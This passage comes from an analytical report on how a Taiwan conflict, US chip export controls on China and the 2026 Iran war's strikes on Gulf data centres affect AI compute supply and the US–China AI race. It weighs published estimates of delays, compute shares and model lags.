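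American data centres and Chinese fabs are more likely to become targets if the United States fights. Almost 90% of Kavanagh's experts doubted that it would stay out entirely, but they disagreed about whether it would send troops or only weapons. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) worries that TSMC's American investments could help draw the United States into a war, and argues that protecting the company's plants in Taiwan would not justify one.

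### From 20 months to 15 years

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites both ends of the range. The 20-month estimate is for how long other firms would need to catch up with TSMC. That is plausible for the technology, since Intel and Samsung already make 2-nanometre chips. But 20 months is too short to build enough factories to replace Taiwan's, because a single leading-edge factory takes four to five years.

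The estimate of 15 years comes from a 2022 newsletter on what would happen if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry. Its author predicted that world output of all chips, not only those for AI, would fall to the level of the early 2000s for "perhaps 15 years". The author thought Samsung's and Intel's fabs would stop too, because they need materials from Taiwan, and that engineers elsewhere would have to relearn what TSMC's staff know. The newsletter gives no calculation for the 15-year figure.

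The prediction fails without that assumption about materials. By the older TrendForce estimate, Taiwan had 68% of capacity at 16 nanometres and below, so the third or so located elsewhere would survive, along with many fabs that make simpler chips. Replacing the materials might take years, but 15 years seems too long. TSMC's Arizona fab has also reached yields comparable to those in Taiwan, which shows that the company's knowledge can be transferred. However, Taiwanese engineers helped with that transfer, and a war might trap them on the island.

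A 2023 forecast by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders falls between these extremes. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to estimate a less than 1% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Recent progress makes that estimate look far too low, but the step on war is worth considering separately. They gave a 30% chance that war would derail progress, with an invasion of Taiwan as their main example.

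They expected the loss of TSMC to delay AI by "a handful of years". Nvidia would have to win capacity at Samsung from existing customers, redesign its chips for Samsung's process and fix early production faults. The industry would then have to build new fabs while investors worried that the war might spread.

One reader objected that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel perhaps two, and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung to make its graphics chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that Apple could outbid Nvidia for Samsung's capacity, and that by 2035 AI chips might already fill Samsung's factories.

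The objection has become technically stronger. The reply about Apple is less convincing now, since AI companies have been driving up the price of the memory that phone makers need. But Samsung and Intel are still too small to meet AI's demand for wafers, and most advanced packaging is in Taiwan. Rivals could therefore shorten the shortage once designers had adapted their chips, but could not prevent it. For a war that destroyed the fabs, a few years is the most credible of these estimates. That is the delay to the supply of chips, and the delay to AI itself would probably be shorter.

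### Who would gain

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests, with little confidence, that the United States might keep much of its advantage in compute, because China would lose its supply of Taiwanese chips too. If each side also disabled the other's fabs, America's larger stock of installed chips might be decisive.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation, is more pessimistic about America's prospects. It is based on AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, in which a fictional American company starts with about nine times the compute of its Chinese rival. An invasion cuts the flow of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18. The US government responds by giving the leading company its competitors' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. In one version, where progress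 depends on the square root of compute and China steals an American model, the United States ends up eight months ahead if the invasion happens in November 2026, but only three months ahead if it happens in March 2026. If progress is proportional to compute, the lead can disappear.

Those dates have passed without an invasion, but the simulation also has a flaw that would affect any invasion date. In its text, a war leaves both countries with only domestic chips, but its code slows only the American company, while the Chinese company's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. With the November invasion and the larger cut, the Chinese company has more compute than the American one after 13 months. If the war also cut the Chinese company's new supply to a third, the share that China made at home in the earlier illustration, overtaking the American company would take 23 months.

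Even the 23-month estimate is optimistic about China, because it assumes that China's domestic production grows fivefold a year during a war. The United States would probably keep a smaller lead in compute for the first year or two. After that, the outcome would depend on whether chip production grew faster in Arizona or at Huawei's suppliers.

### A war that has nothing to do with AI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that most AI forecasts that include a conflict over Taiwan assume it would be about AI. In one scenario it cites, China blockades the island only in 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts do not mention a possible conflict. The post argues that China could easily attack for reasons that predate AI, before either government takes advanced AI seriously. It adds that forecasters may leave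 such shocks out of their models, but should say so and estimate the risk.

The American officials' account supports the claim about motives. They think China's timing will depend on an election, the purges and the readiness of its forces, none of which has anything to do with AI.

The claim that war may come before superintelligence is weaker than when the post appeared. The claim relied on some of AI 2027's forecasters having moved their median date for superintelligence into the 2030s, and the post says that readers who expect it sooner should worry less about war. Progress in 2026 supports an earlier date. At the pace METR measured in November, time horizons would reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027, six years earlier than Whitfill and colleagues forecast. A one-month horizon is not superintelligence, and the trend may not last. But if superintelligence arrived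 by the end of 2027, the chance of an invasion first would be roughly one in ten, compared with one in three if it took until 2030.

### Combining the probabilities with the delays

To find the average delay from war, multiply the chance that each kind of conflict happens before a given milestone by the delay it would cause, and add the results:

average delay = P(invasion) × delay from invasion + P(blockade only) × delay from blockade

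Suppose that without a war AI would reach some milestone at the end of 2030. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of an invasion before then, which would delay AI by 24 months, and a 20% chance of a blockade that never becomes an invasion, which would delay it by six. The average delay is 4.8 + 1.2 = 6 months. If the milestone were due at the end of 2027, the chances might each be 8%. The delays might also halve, because developers would already have installed most of the chips they needed. The average delay would then be just over one month.

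The average delay is a poor guide to what will happen, because in the 2030 example there is a 60% chance of no delay and a 20% chance of a two-year delay. Adding the average to an AI forecast that already allows for war would count the delay twice.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders needed a different calculation because they were forecasting whether AI would arrive by 2043. A delay of a few years would not matter if AI would otherwise have arrived long before then. If it would otherwise have arrived in the last five or ten years of the period, they thought the delay might have an even chance of pushing it past 2043. In that case, a 20% chance of war would lower the chance of meeting the deadline by about a tenth.

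Both calculations treat the date of war and the date of advanced AI as independent. They may not be, because a government that sees its rival approaching superintelligence has a new reason to attack. Faster AI progress leaves fewer years for a war to come first, but it may make war more likely in each of those years.

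## Export controls on chips for China since 2022

The United States has been withholding AI chips from China for four years. These export controls are the longest real test of what happens when one side in the AI race restricts the other's chip supply, whereas a war over Taiwan remains hypothetical. Throughout that time, Chinese developers have had far less compute than American ones, and their best models have stayed several months behind. The controls may explain anywhere from one or two months of that lag to all of it.

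### Rules and reversals

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China as early as 2019, added AI chips in 2022 and tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The same idea was behind the Cold War embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc.

The October 2022 rules banned chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it in China until a revision a year later banned it too. Its next chip for China, the H20, had plenty of fast memory but did arithmetic at about 15% of an H100's speed. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

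A bigger reversal followed with the H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has more memory. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, and in January 2026 US officials began reviewing applications one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the arrangement imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. By 11 May the US government had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

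In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The company did not explain the decision, and its American licences were still valid.

That same month Washington closed a gap that had been open since 2022. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in other countries, such as Malaysia. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sellers anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get one. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory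 measure, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. The rule counts linked sites together, but a Chinese company could presumably still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected sites, which would work for serving users but not for training a frontier model.

The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sold there could be sent on to China. It formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited compute exports to most of the world but was never enforced by the Trump administration.

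American officials disagree about how strict the controls should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the present limits are enough, but many in Congress disagree. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review each licence.

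### Smuggling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules. Senators from both parties also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China.

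Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. City Journal reports that the hardware from a single smuggling bust is typically worth more than the bureau's yearly enforcement budget, which suggests that inspectors catch only a small part of the trade. It also cites the analysts Grunewald and Fist, who expect smuggling to become China's main source of AI compute.

Prices give a better idea of how scarce the chips are. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. These figures come from one anonymous source in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), so they are rough. But the increase far exceeds the 30% rise in chip rental prices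 mentioned earlier, so Chinese buyers probably face a much worse shortage than the general one.

Taiwan may soon help enforce the export controls. Selling AI chips to China without permission is not a crime in Taiwan, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). The government is considering curbs matching America's, though its leaders are uneasy about restricting the industry behind the island's stock market boom. Since companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, a Taiwanese law would cover sellers that American investigators find hard to pursue.

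### China's countermeasures

China's strongest response has been to restrict its own exports. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets that contain them, which manufacturers need for cars, weapons and precision machinery. The immediate trigger was a round of American tariffs, but *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) also interprets the move as a reply to widening American technology restrictions. When Washington allowed H20 sales again that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over magnets. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China's leverage may weaken with time, but so far it has made the chip controls negotiable, which they were not in 2022.

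Beijing has also limited what its own companies buy. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the government had not approved large imports into the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* notes that Hong Kong lacks the electrical power to run them. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials reportedly told developers that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for inference (running trained models).

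Judging by the American developers' shares given earlier, the world had roughly 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China had a tenth of that, the stockpile of 600,000 H200s would increase its computing power by between a third and a half. The stockpile is about the same size as SpaceXAI's entire supply at the time.

There is some reason to doubt that the stockpile holds 600,000 H200s. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would have cost $12 billion, five times Nvidia's sales to China in its latest quarter. Either most of the sales came earlier or the anonymous sources exaggerated. But even if the stockpile were half as large, Beijing would still have chosen recently to keep more H200s out of the mainland than it has let in.

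ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have found a partial substitute for restricted chips. The three Chinese companies ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but allowed under American rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, the companies could use the cards to serve customers and keep their better chips for research.

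### How much compute China has

Published estimates of China's share of the world's compute range from 10% to 21%, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | China | United States | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by performance | about 10% | 72% | AI compute acquired since 2022 |
| Epoch AI, by number of chips | about 18% | – | AI chips |
| Simulation of attacks on compute | about 14% | – | Starting point for a forecast of AI compute |
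| Wu Hequan | 21% | 46% | "Global computing capacity" |

Epoch AI's figures draw mainly on customs records. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so the island's exports show where most of them went next. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the performance, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so the gap is still widening.

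Customs records can miss chips that smugglers later move from one country to another. They also show where a chip is, which may not be where its user is. If a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia, the chips there are not counted in China's share. This is one reason to think that 10% understates the compute Chinese developers have been able to use, at least until the rule on remote access.

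According to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave the 21% figure at an industry conference and predicted that China's share would reach 30% by 2030. Wu's definition probably includes ordinary servers, which American rules mostly don't restrict. If so, the figure is a poor measure of computing power for AI.

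Domestic production is the main way China could escape the controls, but it is still small. Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, so it has to expose each layer of a chip several times with older equipment, which is slower and leaves more chips defective. The other limit is high-bandwidth memory. The United States banned its sale to China in December 2024, and Chinese memory makers are still learning to produce it. A processor without enough of this memory spends much of its time waiting for data, so more output from SMIC would not by itself give Huawei more usable accelerators.

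If its output grew twice as fast as Nvidia's every year, Huawei would need nearly five years to catch up. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

### The gap in months

The usual way to measure the lead is to take a Chinese model's score on a test and find how much earlier an American model first reached it. Epoch AI did this with an index that combines many benchmarks and found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag of six or seven months mentioned earlier for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comes from applying the same method to cyber tasks alone.

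Other estimates of China's lag are less precise. In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick put it at "only a few months". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at several months or more, with a clear American lead in mathematics, coding and long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese developers had appeared to be catching up with American ones since May 2026, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 alarmed Washington and Wall Street when it came out in July. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it, and Chinese models of this kind cost businesses much less to use than American ones. Four months later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months between Chinese and American models, attributing it partly to the export controls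 and a crackdown on copying from American models. Both accounts could be right, because a lag measured this way drops whenever a strong Chinese model appears and then grows until the next one, so a change of two or three months within a year means little.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model seven months behind could handle tasks half as long as the leader's. At the pace METR measured in November, a doubling every 3.6 months, a model with the same lag can handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

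The American share of computing power is about seven times China's. At recent growth of 2.5-fold a year, a sevenfold increase takes about 26 months, so Chinese developers are about two years behind in hardware but only about seven months behind in models.

### What the controls sped up

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a Chinese developer training a competitive model with less computing power. The final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report. Meta had used about 31 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, and V3 performed at least as well. DeepSeek saved compute by designing V3 to use only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each piece of text, and by doing much of the arithmetic at lower precision.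 It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, which was a bigger problem on the H800 because of its slow links.

That last measure shows both effects of the controls. They pushed engineers to find a clever solution, but it used up 15% of every chip. The larger savings are harder to attribute to the controls, because every developer wants cheaper training, and researchers at Google had popularised the technique of using only part of a model at a time years before. The chip-hours also exclude experiments, which usually use more computing power than the final training run.

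DeepSeek also published its methods, so an American developer with many times as many chips could apply them. If the controls did push Chinese engineers to find better methods sooner, part of the effect was to speed up AI development everywhere, and China's relative position improved less than the achievement suggests. Limited hardware may also have changed what Chinese companies aim for. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers turning to other kinds of progress under pressure from both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities.

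State funding is only limited evidence that the controls sped up China's chip industry. China's large chip funds date from 2014, eight years before the controls, although the $47.5 billion package came afterwards. SMIC was also already making progress, since TechInsights found one of its 7-nanometre chips in a Bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the controls. The controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers more by giving them customers than by prompting state funding. Chinese AI companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have to help Huawei improve its software, which they would otherwise have little reason to struggle with.

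Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 because it lacked compute. The Financial Times reported that the company, encouraged by officials, had first tried to train the model on Huawei's chips and returned to Nvidia's after repeated failures. So the delay came partly from Beijing's wish to replace American chips and partly from the American ban.

### Studies of firms and patents

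The best-known economic studies cover restrictions that are broader or older than the AI chip rules. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, examined American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers also cut ties with some Chinese customers that the government had not targeted, and they did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank loans fell.

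Those losses matter for the race because a supplier's profits pay for its research. But Nvidia differs from the average company in the study because, while AI chips are scarce worldwide, it can usually sell the chips it cannot sell in China to buyers elsewhere.

The economists Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patent records from the first two decades of this century to measure how far Chinese and American technologies had separated. Where they separated more, Chinese firms filed more patents, but their productivity and market value fell. This is consistent with cut-off firms working hard to reinvent things they used to buy. The evidence is only suggestive for AI chips, because the study ends before the 2022 rules began and China has long subsidised patents, which makes patent counts a poor measure of quality.

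Directly estimating the export controls' effect on Chinese AI would require a comparison group, and there is no obvious one because the rules affected every Chinese developer at once and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Researchers might learn more by comparing Chinese laboratories that depended on the banned chips in 2022 with similar ones that had little use for them. That would measure the effect on research papers better than the effect on the leading models.

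### How much of the lag the controls explain

Without controls, China might still have had less compute, because its companies have less money. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1 per year. Suppose free access to chips would have left the two countries with compute in that ratio instead of 7 to 1. At 2.5-fold annual growth, China would be 20 months behind in hardware instead of 26, so the controls would account for six months of the hardware gap. If the gap between models shrank in the same proportion, the controls would account for one to two months of it.

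This estimate is probably too low. Alibaba planned its spending knowing that it could not buy the best chips, and might have spent more if it could. The applications to sell 3.4 million H200-class chips also suggest that China would have bought more, since those chips would provide two to three times all the AI compute China seems to have had at the end of 2025. But sellers who expect officials to cut their requests have a reason to inflate them, so real demand may have been smaller. At the other extreme, if China would have matched America chip for chip, the controls could explain all seven months, but they can't explain more than that unless China would have taken the lead.

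The controls also started to work later than their dates suggest. Leading chips stay useful for about four years, so Chinese companies can still train models on H800s they bought in 2023. Huawei also built up reserves. In 2025 Gregory Allen of CSIS reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that reached Huawei despite the ban, enough for about a million of Huawei's best AI chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticizes Washington for taking months to act on warnings and for letting chips well suited to running models flow to China until recently. Because the rules were only partly enforced, these four years provide less evidence about the effects of export controls than four years of a real cut-off would.

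Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one, makes the lag even harder to interpret, because the benchmark scores of a Chinese model trained on an American model's answers reflect American compute as well as Chinese. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) calls the practice a new challenge to the chip restrictions, and American officials have warned that some forms of it may violate intellectual property law. If distillation accounts for most of Chinese developers' progress, the controls may have done far more damage to China's ability to advance independently than the seven-month lag suggests. That damage would become visible only if the distillation stopped or if China tried to move ahead of American models.

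### Time bought or a competitor built

RAND makes the best case that the controls worked, arguing that they have slowed China substantially by raising its costs, even though they came late and some chips still got through. Competitive Chinese models do not disprove this, because a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. A shortage first affects the wider industry, where companies run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. The statements and actions of Chinese companies and officials fit this account. DeepSeek's chief executive has called access to advanced chips the company's biggest problem, and Beijing wants to save its H200s for training.

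The shortage may get worse as more people use AI. Li reports a forecast by China Telecom's research institute that China's use of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, will grow from 100 quadrillion in 2026 to more than 35 quintillion by 2030. Use would more than quadruple each year, much faster than worldwide chip sales have grown recently. More efficient models could make up some of the difference.

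Anthropic goes further than RAND and warns that China could catch up using American compute if the US government does not close the loopholes in its export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policy it recommends.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued the opposite. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%, leaving the rest to local rivals. Nvidia has even more money at stake than Anthropic, but its lost sales are evidence that the controls gave Huawei room to grow. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* accepts that a ban like the one on the H20 might buy time, but says America would gain more from attracting talent and paying for research.

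Both sides implicitly accept that export controls can slow Chinese AI now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later. They disagree about which effect is larger and which comes first. So far the evidence for delay is stronger. Chinese companies still pay triple the old price for an Nvidia chip that is no longer the company's best, and Beijing has had to limit imports to steer them towards domestic chips. Neither would be necessary if Huawei were already a real competitor.

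Several developments over the next two or three years could change that judgement:

- By about 2027 the H800s will be reaching the end of their useful lives. If the controls bite, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen then, even with good engineering.
- American developers are trying to block distillation. A jump in the lag soon afterwards would show that copying had been hiding the shortage.
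- Beijing may at some point let its companies buy freely. If they chose Huawei's chips with Nvidia's on offer at normal prices, the case that America built a competitor would be much stronger.
- China also subsidises older kinds of chips that the controls mostly leave alone. If its AI chipmakers improve faster than those makers do, the ban is a likelier cause than the subsidies.

Whether the policy was wise depends on when the American lead matters most, so even good data on all four would not settle the question. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of whether Washington will bargain with the controls or enforce them, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, as central to the debate. If that process is a year or two away, a few extra months of lead could matter more than a stronger Huawei in 2031. If it is ten years away,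 Huawei will have had time to catch up, and Washington will have given up its best means of pressure for a delay that no longer matters.

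## The 2026 Iran war and the memory-chip shortage

In 2026, a war in the Gulf cut off gas, helium and shipping, and there was also a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Unlike export controls, which keep chips from one country, these shocks affected the whole industry. Both did harm, but the companies that make and buy AI chips mostly got what they needed because they could pay more than other buyers.

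### Strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as the first use of physical weapons against a public cloud.

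Iranian drones hit two of the three Amazon Web Services (AWS) "availability zones" in the Emirates at once. AWS divides each of its cloud regions into these zones, which are separate sites with their own power and cooling, so that customers can carry on if one fails. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, fire-suppression systems soaked some of the equipment, and fire crews shut off the generators. About 60 cloud services in the area went down or ran badly, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment services and delivery apps lost service.

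A drone can disable a data centre without reaching the servers, because data centres depend on cooling units and generators that stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline.

RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life there and learn what the sites did for its enemies' armed forces. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence work with Anthropic's model Claude. Outsiders cannot tell which buildings handle that work, so an enemy can use it as a pretext to attack any of them.

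Iran attacked again in April and July. On 1 April, Kanchwala (2026), in *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services*, reported a missile strike on a telecoms site in Bahrain that houses AWS equipment. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened American technology companies the day before, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In July the Guards fired cruise missiles at AWS in Bahrain. Iranian state media claimed the strike destroyed the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. Satellite images showed damage at two sites but not its severity, according to *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026) in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, which cites Bloomberg.

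Recovery has been slow. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS told customers that it could not restore anything they had stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS said it was replacing the equipment but gave no date. This slow recovery is consistent with the one to three years assumed earlier for rebuilding data centres after an attack. The simulated attacks also suggested that an attacker who strikes repeatedly does much more harm than one who strikes once, and the repeated strikes on Bahrain are a small real example.

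None of this noticeably slowed AI. The sites were not AI data centres, and most customers moved to other AWS regions by restoring backups. Amazon kept to its plan to invest $220 billion in 2026 and announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before giving up on the Emirati zone. But customers could move only because AWS had spare capacity elsewhere, and an attack big enough to affect the AI race would leave far less of it.

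### Gulf projects and Gulf money

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with an accurate map of OpenAI's Stargate UAE site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

Stargate UAE is a $30 billion first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. People familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the Emirates would probably replace the single campus with a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead at its existing site, with some added protection.

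Nagraj (2026) writes in *UAE–US AI Campus* that builders have since finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that commissioning has begun and that crews are mobilising for the next phase. The original plan was to bring those 200 megawatts online in 2026, so the war seems to have delayed this part of the project by a few months at most.

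OpenAI was supposed to take a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease by September, sixteen months after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. This is roughly what the Carnegie model described earlier would predict for a long war.

The nineteen-fold rise in the cost of war insurance mentioned earlier might make a private developer withdraw. Soliman (2026) points out in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Gulf governments are less likely to do so, and that they often fund these projects themselves, which takes much of the risk off their American partners.

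Soliman argues that Iran's strikes failed. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar still plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity between them, and the investment firm Brookfield has confirmed a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar. The region is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A reply from a Gulf data centre takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach South Asia, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. The Gulf would keep that advantage if it spread its computing across smaller sites, since serving users does not require one enormous site, but training a frontier model is harder to split up.

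Soliman is less convincing on air defence. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 struck, and 5,208 drones, of which 253 struck. Soliman concludes from these interception rates of 93% and 95% that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible". But if each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends fourteen at one site has about an even chance of hitting it. Drones are cheap, and a data centre's chillers are exposed because they sit outside. Soliman also relies on what Gulf officials said in conversation, and they have good reason to sound determined. American companies have mostly kept quiet about their plans.

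In its April analysis of the war, Epoch AI worried more about money from the Gulf than about buildings there. The region's sovereign wealth funds hold over $5 trillion, and reported Gulf investments in AI total as much as $300 billion. This money comes from oil. Before the war, about 20 million barrels a day went through the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea. Saudi and Emirati pipelines that bypass the strait were carrying little more than 5 million barrels a day.

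Gulf investment in AI has not clearly fallen so far. OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn, and *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Those talks may not lead to investment, and funds may cut back later if the strait stays closed. Even then, the effect on the global pace of AI development would be small. Epoch AI estimates Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI capital spending may soon pass $1 trillion. If $50 billion of that trillion disappeared and compute fell in proportion, an industry growing 2.5-fold a year would be about three weeks behind. A company that was counting on the money could be set back far more.

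### Gas and helium after the Hormuz closure

Epoch AI analyzed what would happen to AI if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months, which it did. A two-week ceasefire in April was meant to reopen it, but the war went on, and Iran fired missiles at American forces on 28 July after another brief pause (Finley, 2026, *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack*). *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) reports that a dozen commodity vessels crossed on one September weekend. By early December, visible crossings had fallen to 6% of their pre-war level of about 138 ships a day, according to *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (EconoTimes, 2026). The real number is higher because some tankers cross with their transponders off.

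The closure removed a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and by April gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70%. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas. The United States escaped the price increase because it produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not bid up the American price.

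Epoch AI thought higher energy prices were unlikely to stop the chip factories. Even if the price of power rose tenfold, TSMC would still make money, because its electricity bill would be less than 30% of its revenue and its operating margin is above 50%. Existing data centres could also absorb higher prices. Power for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year in the United States, and its owner can rent it out for more than $15,000. Planned data centres are more vulnerable, since an energy shock that raised a project's total cost by 10% to 20% could be enough to get it cancelled.

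Losing the Gulf's helium looked like a greater risk to chipmakers, who use it to cool wafers and as an inert gas. The Gulf, mainly Qatar, supplied about a third of the world's helium, but the chip industry uses only about 24% of the total. The remaining two-thirds could still meet chipmakers' needs if other users, such as operators of medical scanners, went without or paid much more. Epoch AI expected chipmakers to get enough, but admitted that it knew little about helium.

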